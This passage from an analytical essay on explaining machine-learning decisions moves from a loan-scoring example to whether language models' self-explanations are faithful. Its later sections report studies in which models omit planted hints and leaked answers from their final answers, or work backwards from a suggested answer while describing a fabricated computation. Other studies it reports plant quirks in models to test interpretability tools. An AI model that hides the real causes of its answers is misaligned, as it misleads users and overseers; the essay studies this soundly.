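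The bank's network isn't a general-purpose model, so this duty doesn't cover it. For high-risk systems, the Act instead requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, including records of where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. The Commission proposed to postpone this requirement, among others. If the old loan records were unfair, the evidence would be in documents like these, which the applicant has no general right to see, so she would depend on a regulator to ask about them. Zednik accepts some dependence of this kind, and suggests that people who can't learn the relevant facts themselves may have to rely on expert witnesses in court.

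## Whether the finished weights make the training history irrelevant

An engineer who has the loan model's weights and an applicant's form can calculate the score exactly. If someone then hands her the 200,000 old loan records, her prediction won't improve, because the records affected the score only by way of the weights. If y is the output, x the input, W the weights and D the training data, then

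P(y | x, W, D) = P(y | x, W).

Philosophers say that the weights "screen off" the old records from the score. On Salmon's statistical account, the records are therefore irrelevant to the score once the explanation includes the form and the weights. This is the best argument for leaving training out of an explanation.

### When the equation holds

The loan model is a fixed function of its input, so it outputs 0.31 for this input with probability 1, with or without the records. The equation also holds for a language model that picks its next word at random, because the input and the weights fix the probabilities and, given those probabilities, the random draw doesn't depend on the training data.

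But W has to contain everything the system kept from training. Suppose the bank's software subtracts the average income in the old records from each applicant's income before the model reads it. If an engineer stores that average in a separate file and forgets to include it in W, the old records would help her predict the score.

The weights and the input do not fully determine the output if the system can still look things up in its data. A lender might find the ten past borrowers most like the applicant and combine their repayment histories with the model's score. Two lenders with identical weights but different archives could then treat the same applicant differently. Some language model systems similarly search a collection of documents before they answer. One can count the retrieved records as part of the input, so that the weights and input determine the output again, but then the explanation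 has to include those records.

The equation also assumes complete knowledge of the weights. Someone who has only a summary of the network, such as "six units respond to missed payments", can still learn a lot from the records. If they contain no self-employed borrowers, for example, she should expect poor estimates for self-employed applicants. Researchers who study large models are usually in this position, because they can run them but understand only parts of them.

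### Why it proves less than it seems to

Training is a calculation too. If s stands for the seed, the objective and the rest of the training procedure, then D and s together determine the weights, and

P(y | x, D, s, W) = P(y | x, D, s).

A fact can belong in an explanation even if it adds nothing to a prediction. If the training history were irrelevant because the weights are enough to predict the outputs, then the weights would be irrelevant to anyone who knew the data and the training procedure, which few people would accept.

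The weights have a special position, but showing this requires an experiment. If an engineer overwrites them after training, the output follows the new weights, whatever the old training records contain. The weights are therefore the nearer cause of the output, but the records are still a cause. Similarly, a bullet's speed and direction as it leaves the gun determine where it lands, but a court still wants to know who fired it.

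The equation also applies only to explaining the output. It doesn't make the training data irrelevant to explaining the weights. The one-number model from the data attribution example starts at 0 and moves halfway to each data point. It ends at 6.25 after the points 2, 4 and 10, but also after the single point 12.5. Someone who knows only the final number can predict everything the model will do, but can't tell which data produced it or what the result would have been without the first data point. That result would have been 6 in the first run and 0 in the second.

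### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists have a similar problem in explaining animals. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Mayr distinguished proximate causes, such as an animal's physiology, from ultimate causes, which lie in its evolution. He described ultimate causes as "causes that have a history", as quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*.

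Mayr's example was migration. A bird flies south because the days shorten or the temperature drops, which sets off a programme in its genes. It also flies south because natural selection gave its species that programme. A biologist who knew the state of every cell in the bird could in principle predict its departure without knowing anything about its ancestors, so the bird's present state screens off its evolution just as the weights screen off the data. But in an interview for Web of Stories, Mayr held that a full explanation of any biological phenomenon requires both kinds of cause. According to *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, he saw them as answers to different questions, not as alternatives.

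In the same interview he said that inanimate matter has only one set of causes. A trained network doesn't fit this claim neatly. It is inanimate, but like the bird it follows a programme that a long history of corrections produced.

Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour concern its mechanism, development, function and evolutionary history. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, proposed using them as a framework for studying machines, which they wanted scientists to observe in their surroundings as biologists observe animals. For the loan model, the questions might look like this:

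| Question | About a migrating bird | About the loan model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What in the bird responds to shorter days? | Which units carry the effect of missed payments? | Weights and inputs |
| Development | How does a young bird come to migrate? | How did the penalty for missed payments form during training? | Checkpoints or new training runs |
| Function | What does the bird gain by migrating? | What does the penalty contribute to predicting defaults? | Weights and loan records |
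| Evolutionary history | How did migration arise in its ancestors? | Which earlier models and design choices does this one descend from? | The bank's files |

Of Tinbergen's four questions, only the one about mechanism can be answered from the weights alone, and it isn't obvious which of the others covers training. Nesse (2019), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, classes two of the questions as proximate, including development, and two as evolutionary. A training run resembles development, since it changes one network over time. Saphra compares it with evolution because it can leave behind structures that have lost their use, although she grants in her essay in The Gradient that it isn't literally biological evolution. The choice makes little difference here, because both comparisons treat training as separate from mechanism, and Tinbergen himself called his classification "pragmatic rather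 than logical" (quoted in Taborsky, 2014).

Function is the easiest of the four to guess wrongly. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes an African bird, the tawny-flanked prinia, that lays eggs with elaborate markings unique to each female. The markings help the bird recognize the eggs of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests, but European naturalists assumed that they were camouflage. Part of the evidence is that when nesting birds of this sort spread to islands without such parasites, their eggs lose their markings over the generations. Saphra helped test a similar guess about a structure in finished language models that many researchers had considered well understood.

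### Attention to grammar

Some attention heads in BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in hidden words, specialize in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds nests", one head connects "builds" with its subject, "bird", and another connects it with its object, "nests". Two studies from 2019 suggested that these heads matter. Clark and colleagues found that they could read a rough grammatical analysis of a sentence from these heads, and Voita and colleagues found that removing them does more damage than removing other heads.

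Both studies used finished models, so other explanations remain possible. The heads might be a side effect of training that only looks useful. Or the model might have used them early in training and later developed a better method, but by then other parts of the network had adapted to their presence, so removing them still caused damage.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) began with 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. They measured how often each model's strongest attention-head connections matched a standard grammatical analysis. They also tested each model's grammatical ability on 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher score. Across the 25 models, the attention-head measure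 did not correlate significantly with grammatical ability or with the model's error at filling in missing words.

A researcher with only the finished models might have concluded that the heads were unimportant. Checkpoints gave a different impression. Chen and colleagues trained BERT again with three seeds and looked for sudden changes. For a measurement f, they defined the break as the training step t that maximizes

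[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is where the curve bends upwards most sharply over a window of Δ steps. In all three runs, the model's error fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The grammatical heads formed abruptly at the start of this fall. Just as their growth levelled off, grammatical ability began to jump. The same order appeared when the researchers replaced their pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, so it wasn't an artefact of the scoring.

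One thing can precede another without causing it, so they also intervened. They added a term to the training objective:

L = L₀ + λ · Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here L₀ is the usual error, and γ measures the strongest attention between two grammatically connected words. A positive λ penalizes such attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards and promotes it. These were the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

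| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Error (lower is better) | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure prevented the jump in grammatical ability. Promoting it made both the structure and the ability appear earlier, but the model ended up no better at grammar and much worse at filling in words. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure may only need to reach some threshold. This could explain why they found no correlation among the finished models, if all 25 had passed the threshold.

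The researchers conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. That is a little strong, since the suppressed model still scored 67 percent, and guessing would score 50. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The added term may also have affected something closely related to these heads, though they aimed it as narrowly as they could.

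Most surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that suppressing the structure briefly gave a slightly lower error than never suppressing it, though the advantage faded with longer training. During suppression, the model seems to learn a competing strategy that uses more distant context and starts to help at around 6,000 steps. If the researchers stopped suppressing the structure well after that point, it never formed properly, and if they stopped while the competing strategy was still developing, the model did worse on every measure. So the timing of an event in training can determine which structures the finished weights contain.

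None of this refutes the screening-off argument, because the weights and the input determine whether the heads contribute to a particular output. The experiment answers a question about learning, which is whether the model would have acquired its grammar without the heads. Checkpoints can also be useful evidence about the finished model, just as a patient's medical history helps a doctor diagnose a current illness. Studying training can therefore help someone discover an explanation even if the training isn't part of that explanation.

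### Neurons that were useful once

With the grammatical heads, the finished models hid something that had mattered during training. The neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats, can mislead in the opposite way, because they look important in a finished model. Researchers measure their selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and r is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

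Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained image classifiers while penalizing selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond more to some image classes than to others. One network became more than 2 percent more accurate. In another, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, while reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. These results did not explain why networks develop selective neurons at all.

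Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed the neurons through training in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, though not to zero. Switching off the most selective neurons in these layers generally did more damage early in training than later. In the finished network, it did less damage than switching off neurons at random.

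Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty on selectivity in these layers. The network learned much less well when the penalty was there from the start, but accuracy hardly suffered when it began after the first epoch. They therefore regard the selective neurons in a finished network as remnants of early training. They suspect that the network begins with crude shortcuts, in which later layers rely on selective neurons in earlier ones, but they don't know how this helps it to learn. Early selectivity isn't strictly necessary, since the network slowly recovered when they removed the penalty after a few epochs. A weak penalty made little difference whenever it began, which may be why Leavitt and Morcos saw so little harm. In the last layers, however, selective neurons remain important throughout training.

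The finished weights were enough to show that most of these neurons do little now, since researchers had already switched them off and seen little effect. But finding out why the neurons exist required checkpoints and new training runs. Someone who asks what such a neuron is for could reasonably be told either that it does almost nothing for the network's present accuracy or that it is there because the network once used it.

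### Decisions that depend on the seed

The finished weights also don't show what a different training run would have produced. Suppose the bank trains its loan network 100 times, changing only the seed, and all 100 networks are equally accurate. The applicant with three missed payments might be refused by 98 of them. Another applicant, whom the bank refused with a score of 0.21, might be refused by only 54. If the bank had used another seed, he would have had a nearly even chance of getting his loan.

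*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) calls this problem "predictive multiplicity", meaning that equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. Its sources include the random starting weights and the choice of training records, input features and type of model. Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily help, because a more accurate model often has a more intricate boundary between approval and refusal, and small changes in training can then move more people across it. According to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), Paes and colleagues proved in 2023 that some multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite.

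Black and colleagues also discuss models that make the same predictions by different procedures. In one example, two credit models agree on every case, but the explanation for one cites gender and the explanation for the other cites income and tax payments. An engineer can find out which procedure a model uses by studying its weights, but she can't learn from them that the bank might just as easily have ended up with the other model.

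Black and colleagues argue that multiplicity threatens the bank's justification for its decisions, because a rejected applicant can ask why he should accept the refusal when an equally accurate model would have approved him. They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody considered, from a random one, which someone deliberately left to chance. A city that holds a lottery for public housing has chosen to use chance and can defend that choice, but a bank that uses the first network it trains may not know that it made a choice.

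Others are less troubled. Black and colleagues report the legal scholar Pauline Kim's argument that nobody is entitled to have a company choose a particular model over an equally accurate one. They also report Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's view that arbitrariness becomes a problem only when the same algorithm shuts a person out everywhere, for example because all lenders use it. Many other legal scholars want protection even where lenders use different algorithms.

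Whether the bank should tell applicants about the seed's effect depends on how close their cases were. For the man with a score of 0.21, the seed passes Woodward's test for a cause, since changing it could well have changed the result. The seed's value would mean nothing to him, but he would learn more if the bank told him that about half of its equally accurate models would have approved him. He couldn't use this to improve his next application, but it would give him a good reason to ask for a human review. The woman with three missed payments would gain little from hearing that 98 out of 100 models agreed, except perhaps reassurance that her refusal wasn't a fluke.

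The bank would have to do extra work to make such a statement, because it can't get the figure from one set of weights. A score close to the cutoff is only a hint, since retraining may move some applicants' scores much more than others'. *Predictive multiplicity in classification* found that equally good models can give wildly conflicting predictions of whether people will reoffend, and called for developers to measure and report such conflicts. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) treats arbitrary decisions as the result of arbitrary model selection, which suggests that the explanation should cover how the bank chose its model. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) proposes that lenders should have a duty to search for models that discriminate less. A bank that did this could give an applicant a reason for its choice of model.

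### One behaviour, seven ways to train it

The training method can also affect what researchers find when they examine the weights. Researchers often test their tools on "model organisms", language models deliberately trained to behave oddly, so they know what the tools should find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the results depend on the method used to train in the odd behaviour.

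Researchers trained 61 versions of two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with one of three harmless quirks. Some versions stated eight false facts about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and some mentioned submarines in conversations about military matters. The training data varied by method and included example conversations, invented documents that reflected the quirk, and pairs of answers of which one was preferable. In the most realistic method, the researchers added the quirk to the answer pairs that OLMo's developers had originally used. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when a prompt called for it, and almost never otherwise.

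They then tried four tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations and checks how the model's text changes.
- The logit lens translates activations partway through the network into words.
- The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

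The results varied greatly between models that behaved alike. The most realistic training usually made quirks hardest to find with oracles and steering, but otherwise a training method that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard to find. The source of the training data also mattered, since the logit lens and steering generally found less when the researchers generated new submarine data and matched the behaviour again.

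Ninety-six "student" models were also trained on the outputs of models that had the quirks, each starting from a different base model than its teacher. Oracles identified the quirk in 16.3 percent of tests on the students of trained models, compared with 41.1 percent for directly trained models. One possible reason is that the original training texts had an unnatural style that left a trace in the activations of models trained on them, and the students never saw those texts. If this is right, some of the tools' earlier successes came from detecting traces of an artificial training method, and may be weak evidence of how well the tools would work on behaviour that arose in ordinary training.

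The order of the data made little difference, but the researchers tested only three orderings, and only on the cake quirk, which was hard to find in any case. The models were small and the quirks harmless, so larger models with dangerous behaviour might give different results. Models matched on how often a quirk appears may also differ in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good test model should also keep its general abilities and produce natural text and activations. It lists *The Model Organism Lottery* as measuring only the rate of the target behaviour.

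This is a practical objection to ignoring training, though it doesn't contradict the screening-off equation, because the 61 models have different weights. If a tool finds nothing suspicious in a model, that result means little unless the tool has worked on models with similar training. The tools also generally worked best when the researchers compared a model with its version from before it acquired the quirk. That earlier version adds nothing to a prediction of the finished model's outputs, but it helped the researchers see what the finished weights were doing.

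### What someone with only the weights can find out

Someone with the loan model's weights and an applicant's form can compute the score, test which entries would change it, and trace the effect through the network with activation patching. She can also check whether the model uses postcodes, or whether a particular group of units still affects its output. Her tools may be unreliable, but the facts she is looking for depend only on the weights and the inputs. She can therefore explain why the model gave an applicant a score of 0.31 without referring to the training history.

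She also needs the records to judge whether the penalty for missed payments reflects a real pattern among borrowers or the harsh bookkeeping of former loan officers. To find out why the penalty formed, she needs checkpoints or new training runs, as researchers did to trace the origin of induction heads. To find out whether another seed would have led to a different decision, she has to retrain the model.

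Weights sometimes contain clues to their history, as when a language model can recite a passage from its training data. But different histories can lead to the same weights. If a second bank copied the first bank's weights, the two models would compute the same score for each applicant by the same mechanism. An explanation of why the second bank's model penalizes missed payments would still have to mention the copying.

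## Whether a model's account of itself can stand in for its internal process

The bank's network outputs only a number, so it cannot explain why it scored an applicant at 0.31. If the bank had screened applications with a language model instead, the applicant could have typed "Why did you refuse me?" and read a fluent paragraph about her missed payments. If such paragraphs were accurate, there would be much less need to trace activations. But the paragraph would itself be an output, produced by the same kind of calculation as the refusal.

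Language models write about their own workings in three ways. An explanation after the fact answers a question about an output the model has already given. A chain of thought is text in which the model works through a problem step by step before answering, so it can affect the answer. A report on activations describes the model's internal state, such as whether a researcher has just tampered with it. A model could be reliable in one of these ways and very unreliable in another.

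### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Researchers at Anthropic asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. The explanation from inputs is that the model gave 95 because the researchers asked it to add those two numbers.

A map published in March 2025 shows the features that led the model to answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59. They formed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to one for a sum ending in 5, as if the model had memorized a table of one-digit additions. Together the paths determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

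The last-digit feature was also active in a task that didn't ask for a sum, when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests.

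When asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer, but the map showed the two paths instead. The reply has behavioural faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness. It also proves that the answer is 95, and a pupil checking her homework would find it more useful than the map.

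The researchers suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts. It learned to do sums because training adjusted its weights until its predictions were right, and nothing required the two skills to agree. This explanation is plausible but not established. One could test it by training a model on texts that teach addition by some other method. If the model then described that method while its features stayed the same, the result would support the explanation.

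This example covers one sum in one model, and the mapping technique can miss parts of a calculation. Jia and Mu (2026) add in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that the technique is too laborious to use on more than individual examples.

### Could the explanation have been accurate?

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a language model's accounts of its own outputs never explain the mechanism that produced those outputs. When a user asks for an explanation of an output, the model runs again, predicting one token after another. To explain the mechanism, the new text would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the output, and it can't reflect these if the model has no access to them while writing. Sarkar holds that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference. He calls these texts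 "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

Sarkar illustrates the harm with two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. He still thinks exoplanations can help people weigh arguments for and against an output, provided the system warns them that it isn't explaining its own behaviour.

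The argument holds only if its "if" clause is true. A language model's attention layers can carry information from the activations at earlier tokens to later ones, so traces of how the model produced O may still be available while it writes E. Experiments can test whether the model uses them. Sarkar is right that a fluent explanation is no evidence that it does, and the addition example fits his account well. But "cannot" is too strong if any experiment shows a report that depends on the activations it describes.

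Human self-explanation is a mixed precedent for relying on a model's account of itself. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people also invent reasons for their behaviour. Sarkar accepts, as Cappelen and Dever do, that human explanations work without mentioning neurons, as one would expect from Dennett's intentional stance. That defends a model's self-explanations as answers to a different question, but it doesn't justify using them in place of a study of its internals.

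### Hints that go unmentioned

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects evidence against reading a model's chain of thought as an explanation, even though it seems more promising than an account written after the answer. In one experiment, reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered models' accuracy by up to 36 percent, but their chains of thought never mentioned the order and instead gave reasons for whichever answer the model had picked.

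Researchers often test this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint caused the change, and an honest account should mention it. Chen, Benton and others at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In later summaries of the result, Jia and Mu say the models mentioned relying on the hint in under 20 percent of cases, while Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gives rates as low as 25 percent for some kinds of hint.

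Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and six kinds of misleading hint. In the 10,506 responses where the model chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint, he searched both the chain of thought and the final answer shown to the user for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint came up | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
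| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Models mentioned the hint in about 88 percent of their chains of thought but in only a third of their final answers. The gap varied widely between models and kinds of hint. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint in most of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 final answers. Models usually cited a professor's opinion openly, but when the hint was information they shouldn't have had, they mostly mentioned it only in the chain of thought.

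The change from 25 to 88 percent does not show progress, because Young counted keywords, and a chain of thought can contain the word "source" or "pattern" without any acknowledgment that a hint determined the answer. He also counted every response that matched the hint, including some that may have been mistakes the model would have made anyway. He reports elsewhere that the choice of scoring method alone can shift such results by up to 30 percentage points. The comparison between the chain of thought and the final answer is more reliable because he scored both the same way, although the chains of thought are much longer and give a keyword more chances to appear. That comparison suggests that an explanation in the final answer leaves out much of what the chain of thought contains.

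Similar gaps appear even when no hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. In its chain of thought, the model explained that the show had been a big hit, which the paper gives as an example of reasoning that leaves out a cause of the choice. The paper also cites models that answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give reasoning to support each answer.

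### When the answer depends on the chain

Unlike an explanation written after the fact, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. If a model writes "the subtotal is 48" and then uses 48, that sentence is one of the causes of the answer, whatever else happens inside the model.

Jia and Mu measured how often this happens. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the corrupted step hadn't determined it. If the answer came out wrong, the error had usually carried through. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google:

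| Type of question | Accuracy without interference | Errors carried through |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics questions had corrupted numbers while the others had corrupted statements, so the table alone doesn't show that difficulty was responsible. Jia and Mu therefore also tested corrupted numbers in a hard arithmetic task and misleading statements in the school mathematics, and found that difficulty mattered far more than the kind of corruption. The corrupted numbers carried through 64.5 percent of the time, compared with only 6.5 percent for the misleading statements.

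A model often doesn't need its chain of thought to answer easy questions, but it is more likely to need it for hard ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports similar findings from two other groups, who concluded that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. It also describes a proposal to treat the chain as part of the model's working memory rather than as a message to anyone.

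Long tasks should be the best case for this view. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in a row before it has to output a token. Adding up fifty prices takes a long series of steps, and at some point the model probably has to write the running total into the text. Jia and Mu varied the difficulty of their tasks but not the length, so their results don't test this directly. A model may also follow an error in the text on a hard question because it doesn't recognize the error. That would show that the text influences the model, but not that the model would have reasoned that way on its own.

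A chain of thought can misdescribe where its steps came from, even when the answer depends on it. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. The feature map showed that it worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the cosine it wrote changed to match. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it got the root right whatever answer they suggested.

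In the cosine problem, the model did use 0.8 to reach its final answer. A reader who corrupted that step, using Jia and Mu's method, might well find that the error carried through and conclude that the chain was faithful. But the chain didn't show where the 0.8 came from. Jia and Mu claim only to measure how the text affects the answer, not whether it reflects the computation that produced the text. A chain of thought can therefore give some of the stages of a long calculation, but it is no better evidence of the internal process behind each stage than the reply about carrying the 1.

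### Reports of inserted concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the third kind of account by changing a model's activations and asking whether it could tell. The method, concept injection, works like this:

1. Record the model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread".
2. Subtract the average activations for many other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for bread.
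3. Tell the model that researchers may insert thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the pattern to its activations while it answers.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written about bread, for example, could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding about 20 percent of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, Opus 4.1 never reported an injection.

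In one odd failure, the model responded to an injection of "ocean" with "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey also warns that successful reports contain details that nobody can check and that the model may have made up, such as the claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

A 20 percent success rate is too low to rely on, but it is enough to counter Sarkar's "cannot", because the prompt was the same with and without the injection and only the activations differed. In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional if he had also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations. The model's account of its own output evidently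 depended on those earlier activations.

Later work has mostly narrowed what these results mean. One worry is that an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, where injections raised the chance of "yes" just as much for questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" Lindsey had checked for this effect in Opus 4.1 and did not find it, so the objection does not apply to his result.

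Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials of Lindsey's main experiment. To separate the two, they added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often labelled these as injections too, even when told how to distinguish them from real injections. The models seem to respond to anything out of the ordinary. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models, which had at least been able to name an injected word while correctly copying out the sentence they were given.

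A model may need even less access to its own workings to locate an injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The finished OLMo 3 32B model answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time. Very early in training, when the model's answers were still no better than chance, a simple probe could already identify the sentence from the activations 98.3 percent of the time. A probe did much better than chance even before training, when the weights were random. The injection leaves an obvious trace, and a model can learn to detect it without any wider access to its own workings. When the injection was moved from the first layer to the seventh, the model's score fell to 37.7 percent.

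Other results are more favourable. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected foreign patterns in their internal activity at moderate rates, with no false positives across many prompts. They concluded that this ability comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have information about their own behaviour that other models lack, although the advantage doesn't carry over easily from one task to another. Neither result shows that a model can describe how it adds two numbers, which is much harder than detecting a foreign pattern.

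### Training models to report

If the reply about carrying the 1 was wrong because training never rewarded a correct one, the obvious remedy is to reward correct replies. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They patched activations in Qwen3-8B, recorded how its answer changed, and trained a copy of the model to predict such results. In a second task, the copy predicted how the answer would change if a hint were removed. For comparison, they trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same data.

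| Model giving the explanation | Patching, exactly right | Hint removal, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen's results | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own results | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Training made by far the biggest difference. The outsider's scores show how much of the task can be done without inside information, and the remaining gap of about 10 points for patching and 25 for hints is the evidence that a model has some advantage in explaining itself. Other differences between the two models could explain part of the gap, but in a related task on Llama's features, a much larger Llama model explained the small model's features no better than the small model did.

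Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the explanations it learns may no longer be accurate. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) expected this to happen in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour, and its behaviour changed slightly despite a penalty for drifting too far. In test cases where the old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time for questions with hints, 82 percent for moral judgements and 63 percent for refusals, although it had been trained only on explanations of the old behaviour.

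They also patched activations at many places in the network and measured how each patch affected the answer and the explanation. Patches that changed one tended to change the other, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53 and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. This is the most direct evidence so far that a self-explanation can use some of the same parts of the network as the behaviour it explains.

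The explanations cover whether an answer would change without a hint, which relates outputs to inputs but still doesn't describe the steps in between. As Singh and colleagues point out about earlier work on self-prediction, a model might manage this by working out what it would answer without the hint and reporting the difference. The explanations would then be a convenient way to run a counterfactual experiment. That might be all an applicant wants, but it wouldn't help an engineer who wanted to know about the two paths that led to the answer 95.

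### What a convincing test would involve

A self-report is evidence about a process only if it depends on that process and not just on what anyone could guess from the text. Lindsey sets four conditions: the report must be accurate, it must change when the internal state changes, that influence must not run through the model's visible output, and the model must internally represent its own state in addition to being in it.

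The fourth matters for whether the word "introspection" applies, but it seems unnecessary here. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. They rightly deny that this is self-monitoring, but the rule could still be an excellent alarm. Similarly, a thermometer gives good evidence of the temperature without representing itself as hot, though someone must have checked it against temperatures measured another way.

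For the addition example, a check of that kind might go as follows:

1. Train two copies of a model to add by different methods, one by carrying and one by the two paths, until their answers are the same. Confirm the difference by patching.
2. Ask each copy how it adds, having taught neither of them to describe its method. The two descriptions should differ, and each should fit its own copy.
3. Switch one copy's method by changing its activations, leaving the prompt alone. Its description should switch too.
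4. Disturb the activations at random, just as severely. The description should not switch.
5. Show another model the same conversations and have it guess the method. It should do worse.

The last two steps guard against known mistakes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that earlier studies matched their random disturbances by size rather than by how much damage they did, so a model might have been reporting damage in general. It adds an observer that sees only the visible text. Singh and colleagues show the need for such an observer in two earlier studies, where models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. This looked like self-knowledge, but simple classifiers that saw only the input words did about as well or better.

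Passing the test would justify some trust in a model's answers about how it does addition. Extending that trust further would require tests on processes unlike those in the first. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) gives a modest reason for hope, since a model with 7 billion weights learned to name injected concepts that had played no part in its training. But the model had been trained on the task of naming injected concepts. A model that can reliably say whether a hint changed its answer might still falsely claim that it adds by carrying the 1.

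## Explanations that hold only for one state of the system

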